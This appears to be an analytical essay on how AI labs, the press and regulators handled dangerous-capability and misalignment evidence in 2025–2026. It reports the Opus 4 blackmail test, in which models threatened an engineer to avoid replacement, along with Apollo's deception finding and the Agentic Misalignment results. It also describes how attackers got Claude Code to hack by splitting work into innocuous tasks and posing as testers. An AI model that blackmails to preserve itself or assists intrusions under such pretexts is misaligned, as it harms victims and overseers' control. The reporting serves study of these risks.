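The largest public test of whether such models help novices in practice began a month after the Opus 4 launch. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless stand-in, got no instructions beyond the goals and safety training, and had to identify the right materials themselves.

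The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), although a difference that size could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

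The null result on the main measure is only weak evidence against an effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the completion rates.

The trial is still the best evidence about how much models like Opus 4 helped novices, and it suggests that the help was modest. Anthropic's participants wrote plans, while the trial's novices had to make the experiments work, which seems to have been harder. The models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents, although Opus 4 had improved most at sequence design in Anthropic's tests. There, it had specialised software and prompts that Anthropic had refined, whereas the novices had a chat window and four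 hours of training. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So Anthropic's precaution may well have been unnecessary for the average beginner. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested mostly students, not determined attackers, and a skilled user or better software might get more out of the same models. They also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real attacker with or without AI. And they tested models from mid-2025, so their result doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

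### The judgements of 2026

By then Anthropic had changed how it judged biological risk. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's February 2026 policy, reports that Anthropic puts less weight on whether a score rules a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment. The notes say that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has probably crossed CB-1, the company's level for help with known weapons. Anthropic had been unable to answer a similar question about Opus 4.

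In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged the model to be below CB-2, the level for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two classifications for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September. More than a year after Opus 4, the Mythos 5 and Opus 5 cards still used the precautionary wording "we treat the model as having" the lower capability.

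The doubt has therefore moved from whether models can help beginners make known weapons to whether they can help expert teams make new ones, where there is less evidence. In its review of the September decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the case for staying below CB-2 depended on people working with the model and seeing it fail at strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May. Expert sessions are slow and hard to repeat, and outsiders cannot check them as they could check a score. A randomised trial like the one with novices would be even harder to arrange, since it would need many specialists working on something close to a new weapon.

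### The blackmail test

The other finding came from Anthropic's first broad assessment of how a model behaves when its goals conflict with those of the people using it. The testers told Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that a new AI system would soon replace Opus 4, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

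Opus 4 often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and having the same values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also made threats, but less often.

Anthropic cautioned that the testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic wrote that extreme actions like this were rare and difficult to provoke in the final model, that the model nearly always described them openly, and that the company saw no sign of them in ordinary use. It did not consider its concerns about the model's behaviour a major new risk. The passage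 on blackmail does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot work out the margin of error on the 84% figure.

Apollo Research, an outside group, had separately tested an early version of Opus 4. It found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally". Anthropic attributed the deception largely to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault it later reduced. It believed the final model behaved about as well as other released models, but had no results from Apollo's tests on that model to confirm this.

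In June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in a similar blackmail scenario. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Opus 4's rate had risen from 84% to 96% when the scenario changed, so neither figure is a good guide to how the model behaves in general. But the behaviour is unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's training, because other companies' models also resorted to blackmail.

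The researchers also asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Runs ended in blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was a test. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real. Or some runs may have had features that made them both more convincing and more likely to end in blackmail. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in actual use.

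### How the caveats fared in the press

PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline but left out that the company in the test was fictional and that the model lacked alternatives. The same headline included Apollo's finding about deception as if it applied to the model on sale, though Apollo had tested an early version. Anyone who saw only the headline would have thought that an outside expert had condemned the released product. In the article itself, PC Gamer was calmer and told readers not to "run for the hills".

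Fortune (2025) explained that the testers had given the model survival-like objectives and denied it ethical options. It concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning under those conditions, which is a fair summary. The Stack, a technology news site, covered both findings and noted, as TIME had not, that critical errors by the models would have stopped many would-be attackers.

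The most serious mistake was connecting the two findings. Notebookcheck reported many of Anthropic's caveats about blackmail accurately, but then wrote that the frequency of the behaviour "underscores why" Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had chosen ASL-3 because of weapons, and the safeguards it added narrowly target help with weapons, so they would not stop a model from threatening an engineer. A reader of the article would have believed that Anthropic had dealt with the blackmail by adding them.

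### Whether a model can "scheme"

Some scientists objected to using words such as "blackmail", "deception" and "scheming", which describe what people intend, for language models. In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known attempt was the psychologist Herbert Terrace's project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Terrace was encouraged at first, but concluded from video recordings that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

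Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition, and are too quick to attribute human traits to the system. A language model was trained on many stories in which a cornered character blackmails someone, and a prompt that supplies a secret, a threat and a deadline sets up a similar story. On that reading, the model is completing the story, and saying that it wants to survive adds nothing to the explanation.

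Parts of this criticism have good answers. A threatening email from an AI system with access to a real company's accounts could do the same damage whether or not the system wanted anything. Researchers can also define "scheming" by behaviour, as covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and count how often it happens without claiming anything about a mind. And the Opus 4 test went beyond a single anecdote by including a comparison, which showed that the rate of threats changed with the values of the replacement system.

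These replies defend the research more than its vocabulary. "The model produced a threat in 84% of runs when we left it one other option" has the same content as Anthropic's finding but is less likely to suggest that the model was frightened. The criticism of controls matters more to readers of a system card. To learn whether the threat of replacement affects the model's behaviour, a tester has to run the same scenario without it and report both rates.

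Later results are difficult to compare with the 84%. Anthropic began running these tests routinely, and its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published that August, has a section on them. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, the company rated the overall risk from the model's own behaviour as very low and reported no new concerning tendencies. OpenAI's test of whether Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would pursue forbidden targets used quite different temptations from Anthropic's.

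A rate of zero in the original blackmail scenario would now be hard to interpret, because the scenario is famous and developers train models on text from the internet. A newer model might avoid blackmail because its developers had improved its behaviour, or because its training data included descriptions of the test. Anthropic had already seen a similar effect in an early version of Opus 4, which sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's published experiments, probably because the transcripts were in its training data.

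### Why the press and officials took up different findings

The Stack described the blackmail as "grabbing more headlines" than the biology, probably because it was easier to follow. The story had characters, a secret and a percentage, and required no knowledge of virology. Anthropic could also publish the whole blackmail scenario, but it withheld some of the biology thresholds and results because they were sensitive, which left readers with a doubt about what the model might do.

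Governments were more interested in biology, and had been before Opus 4. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons security had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024, and the British and American AI institutes analyzed chemical risks. Hong and colleagues note that both governments and companies have called AI-driven biological risk one of the most important emerging risks to study. Officials already have agencies, laws and specialists for weapons, so someone is already responsible for handling a warning about a novice with a pathogen. No agency was obviously responsible for an AI system that threatens an imaginary engineer, and UK AISI's researchers responded with an argument about method.

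The companies, in turn, use official warnings to support their own. When Anthropic explained in 2026 why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it cited the annual threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats. The assessment independently supports the claim that hostile states pose a danger, but it doesn't support any claim about what a particular model can do.

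Publishing the blackmail result also had a downside for Anthropic. The headlines in May were about Claude because Anthropic had tested Claude and published the rate. Fortune pointed out that the company had released a full safety report with its model at a time when Google and OpenAI faced criticism for late or missing ones. Anthropic's researchers, not Google's, also published the June study that found the same rate in a Google model.

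## Models released with late or missing safety reports

A company that publishes no safety report avoids headlines like those Anthropic got for its blackmail test. In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released a model without the usual safety report.

| Model | Public release in 2025 | First safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March, as a "preview" | Six pages on April 16, and a longer report in late June | It had tested the model, and details would follow |
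| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | The model was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | A model card dated August 20 | It had run internal evaluations |

### Three launches

Google had made the most explicit promises. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report for every major model more powerful than the current state of the art, including dangerous-capability tests where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul it also promised to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders had helped assess its models. The White House promise almost certainly applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

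On April 2, Google told the two reporters that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Two weeks later, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had broken its commitments (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

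Under this schedule, a preview did not count as a full release, although Google was already making the model widely available to American college students. OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" that February and still published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for Google's thin card, and outsiders could not tell which was right: either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had finished them and was holding back the results until every user had the model.

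In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name its outside testers. Google told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had therefore withheld a mildly favourable fact for months, so a company's silence doesn't necessarily mean it is hiding something bad.

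The wording of OpenAI's promises gave some support to its reason for skipping a report on GPT-4.1. The White House pledge covered only models beyond the state of the art, and OpenAI's own reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so safety results for GPT-4o could not replace results for GPT-4.1. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought people could reasonably disagree about whether such models need testing, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment. Two months before the launch, OpenAI (2025) had told governments that it remained committed to its summit promises. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told a Senate hearing that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements that included publishing test results. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress,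 quoted this statement in a letter to him.

Outsiders did some of the missing safety testing. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* covers a test by SplxAI, a company that sells such testing. SplxAI set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic or allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, which favoured the older model, and GPT-4.1 did better after the testers spent four to five hours writing new ones. The result matters to a bank that upgrades its chatbot without rewriting the instructions, but it has little bearing on whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a weapon, which nobody outside OpenAI could judge. In May, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal results more often,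 according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level", and neither Musk nor the xAI team mentioned that Grok had been producing antisemitic posts the day before, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noticed. A week later there was still no system card. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained as well, and Futurism repeated Barak's point that even the Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes such cards. Both critics worked for competitors, and Barak's employer had skipped a report three months earlier, but anyone could check that xAI's was missing.

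Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, evaluated the model and found it "less aligned" than comparable models on the service, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. The evaluation also found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the launch.

### Should readers assume the worst?

There is an economic argument for treating a missing safety report as a bad sign. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, buyers should take silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Economists call the process that leads to this result "unravelling".

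Suppose three AI companies each test a new model for safety, and the models score 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company got which, and each company wants customers to think its model is as safe as possible. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model scored the average, 60. The company that scored 90 looks better by publishing, so it does. Customers then assume an average of 45 for the other two, so the company that scored 60 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the remaining company scored 30, even though it hasn't published.

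The conclusion changes when publishing has drawbacks. A report takes staff time, may give competitors hints and may be quoted in a lawsuit. If these drawbacks take 20 points from each company that publishes, the strongest still publishes, because it ends up with 70 instead of 60. The middle company would get 40 by publishing and 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Customers who see no report then can't tell whether a model is middling or poor.

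Inattentive readers also change the result, and most people who use a chatbot have probably never opened a system card. Suppose the strong and middle companies publish, but half of all customers never look for reports and still assume 60 for any model without one. The weakest company then gets an average of 45 by staying silent (half of 60 plus half of 30), compared with 30 if it were honest. Careful customers still draw the right conclusion, but there are too few of them to force the company to publish.

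If nobody can check the reports, the argument fails completely. The weakest company can publish a 90 too, so customers learn to ignore every report and the strongest company cannot stand out. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller could keep quiet but would be caught if it lied. That assumption is doubtful for AI labs because outsiders can rarely repeat their tests.

The argument also depends on the company having a result to hide. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that, without a model card for Gemini, nobody outside Google could know whether it had done any safety evaluations. A missing report could mean bad results, no results, or decent results and a slow approval process. A high score on a test of hacking ability isn't bad news to everybody, since some customers want a model that is good at security work. The missing reports of 2025 are a fair reason to trust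 the companies' procedures less, but they are weak evidence that any of the three models was dangerous.

### Counting what the reports leave out

Most evaluation reports lack the detail readers need to check them. In the June 2026 audit behind its *Evaluation Cards* website, EvalEval collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its software found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported the same test, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers were looking for.

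In the audit, only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. The audit covers ordinary mathematics and coding benchmarks as well as safety tests, so its figures describe evaluation reporting in general. STREAM, the standard that researchers applied to the biology tests for Opus 4, is narrower and more informative about dangerous capabilities.

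Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 indicators, worth a point each. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although Stanford had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The index covers many topics besides safety, including training data and energy use, so a company could lose most of its points even if it reported every hazard test. Statements that disclose too little earn no credit. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives no points for OpenAI's statement that it trained o3 and o4-mini on public information, data from partners and material from users and trainers.

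*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) tries to summarize the public record on AI models in short standard forms. The form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, has "N.A." in every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The form for OLMo-2, an American research model, has a single safety score of 80.6, but the field for what the score measures is blank.

A company can also publish a complete safety report that relies on a test that doesn't matter much. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, before release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger the rule was supposed to address. The following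 week, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. According to the post, xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its rule.

xAI would get credit in a study of completeness for publishing both the limit and the score, and it deserves that credit, because nobody could have caught the violation without those figures. But a score of 40% would have satisfied the rule and told readers almost nothing about whether the model might escape human control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) has separate sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, however, xAI says the document's primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities.

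### What the law now requires

The promises of 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of them compulsory.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and with each new frontier model a report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Largely the same | A summary of the framework and model report, where the public needs it to assess or reduce serious risks; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
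| What they may redact | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Largely the same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish the report no later than the day they deploy the model. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

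Under these rules, xAI would have had to publish a report on Grok 4 on July 9 if the model was above the computing threshold. Google could not easily have avoided the requirement by calling its model a "preview", because SB 53 exempts early access only when its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law replaces the argument over what counts as a "frontier" model with a computing threshold, but OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders couldn't have told whether that model required a report.

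California's attorney general can also seek penalties if a company breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company could reduce its exposure to such complaints by promising less in its framework.

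A $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face the state's heavier duties. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. But European readers may see less than Californian ones, because companies following the EU's Code of Practice send the full report to officials and don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. Signing the Code is optional, although the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Google and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including all three discussed here.

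The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The same four appear in the Grok 4.20 card and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework in 2025, and European rules seem to have led the company to cover it again.

By December 2026 there had been little time for enforcement. The New York law was not yet in force, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine model developers only four months earlier. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and an investigation need not be public, so even if no penalties had been announced, that would not show that companies were complying.

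### What staff may tell outsiders

Employees often know whether a report is missing because the results were bad or because nobody ran the tests. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for better whistleblower protection in a letter covered by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among these recipients. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith.

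OpenAI had brought in one such evaluator, the nonprofit METR, to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company on September 9 to ask why METR and another research group, Redwood, had received data from only a limited period. Three weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme on arguments that models are safe.

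OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

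The researchers gave their side in an open letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak reported being told orally that the reason for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", and added that talking to METR was the job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, describes removing sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

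The stated reason was different in Wang's case. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when Wang asked. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes, according to the letter. The three also deny leaking information about Astra to the news site The Information.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may be unable to describe a breach of confidentiality without repeating the confidential material, but it could have named the rules it thought the researchers had broken. The researchers cannot show what OpenAI's investigators found. If Korbak's account is accurate, one dismissal was connected to contact with an evaluator, but Wang's account does not fit that pattern. Whoever is right, other employees who don't know which conduct led to the dismissals may avoid talking to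 evaluators at all.

OpenAI kept working with METR, although the researchers had feared that it would use their dismissal as a reason to stop. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its models from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told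 NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

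## Anthropic's November 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies, and that the model had done most of the hacking. Outside evaluators with enough access can rerun a lab's tests, but they cannot check a report of hacking this way because the evidence is in the lab's account logs and on the victims' computers.

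### The operation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts, and notifying victims and the authorities. The attackers, whom Anthropic called GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, which could mean that the defences worked or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits.

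The hackers built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which ran common security tools. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told the model it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

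### The wording

Over five weeks, Anthropic described the campaign in the full report, a shorter post with the same title, and testimony to Congress by Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities.

| | Full report | Shorter post | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did 80–90% of | "tactical operations" | "the campaign" | "campaign tasks" |
| The model's mistakes | "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" | "occasionally hallucinated credentials" | "frequently hallucinated" |
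| Human decisions | At "strategic junctures" | Perhaps four to six per hacking campaign | At "various decision points" |
| Reasons for blaming China | None | None | Network infrastructure, choice of targets, working hours |

Anthropic did not explain what it counted to get 80–90%. If it counted commands, almost any automated attack would score highly, because software issues far more commands than people do. If it counted time, the example above would put the human share anywhere from under 1% to 14%. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the attack software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part and "human intensive", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also estimated that the hacking would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.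 That estimate is easier to interpret than a percentage, although Graham later called it preliminary.

Anthropic made a narrow claim about what was new. It believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. The security firm Volexity had already reported in October that suspected Chinese hackers were using language models in their operations, and researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack that year. Both cases are consistent with Anthropic's claim, but they contradict the broader claim that nobody had used AI in a cyberattack before. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) shortened Anthropic's claim to "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack". At the hearing in December, Representative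 Seth Magaziner called it the first known "AI-powered cyber attack against our country".

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the AI's peak request rate in its shorter post from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means about five, the original figure was hundreds of times too high. A commentary by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, still used the old figure after the December hearing. Anthropic wrote that the speed "proves" the hackers used an autonomous model. Several requests a second rule out a person typing each one, but they don't show who made the important decisions.

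Anthropic's admission that Claude made mistakes makes its account more believable, because the mistakes make both the product and the threat look less impressive. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but gave no error rate. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a moderate view in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), saying that the attack was not fully automated but that hackers could now hand large parts of their work to AI.

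### What security staff expect from a threat report

Security companies publish threat reports so that other organisations can look for the same intruders. The most practical part is usually a list of indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A hospital can search its records for these traces to check whether the same group has been inside its network. The companies also commonly match the intruders' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and explain why they blame a particular group.

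Anthropic published none of this. The Stack reported that an offensive security specialist known as djnn listed the missing items and wrote that the report "smells like bullshit". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that defenders could already detect the techniques and that the report contained no "actionable intelligence". The Stack noted that Volexity had included indicators in its October report and that OpenAI had used ATT&CK in a report that same month. It added that Anthropic's security chief had boasted in 2024 about a Claude model finding a complex software flaw, but the model appeared to have invented the flaw.

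BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the espionage report "made up". That is unlikely, because Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had given indicators to outside organisations, which could have exposed a fabrication, and Graham later repeated the main claims to Congress under oath. Exaggeration is harder to rule out, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) focused on that possibility.

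Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Klein said. There are reasonable arguments for not publishing them. *Anthropic’s paper smells like bullshit*, a summary of a Hacker News discussion, includes the point that state hackers change their servers quickly, so published addresses soon go out of date. Publication can also show intruders which of their traces investigators noticed. This group mostly used tools that legitimate testers also use, so searching for their fingerprints would have produced many false alarms.

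But an old address still helps an organisation check whether someone broke in last September, and private sharing doesn't reach anyone without an agreement. These arguments also don't explain why Anthropic published so little about how well the AI worked. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the output was. She also asked for prompts and code samples. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold those, since they might have helped others repeat the attack, but it could have published failure rates safely.

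### The evidence against China

Anthropic wrote in its November report that it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was involved, but gave no reasons. Critics asked Claude whether the report contained any proof, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes Claude's answer that there was "no evidence whatsoever". Anyone who read the report could confirm that the evidence was missing, though Claude's answer doesn't establish who the hackers were.

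Klein gave CyberScoop reasons that week for attributing the campaign to Chinese state hackers, and Graham gave Congress similar ones in December. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched Chinese intelligence interests. Its members worked office hours on Chinese time, took lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese holidays. The working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could copy the schedule. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it.

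Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American service that was likely to catch them, when they could have built something in-house. Saade suggested that they wanted the publicity to send Washington a message. Graham thought the hackers chose Claude because American models were the best available.

### Washington and Beijing

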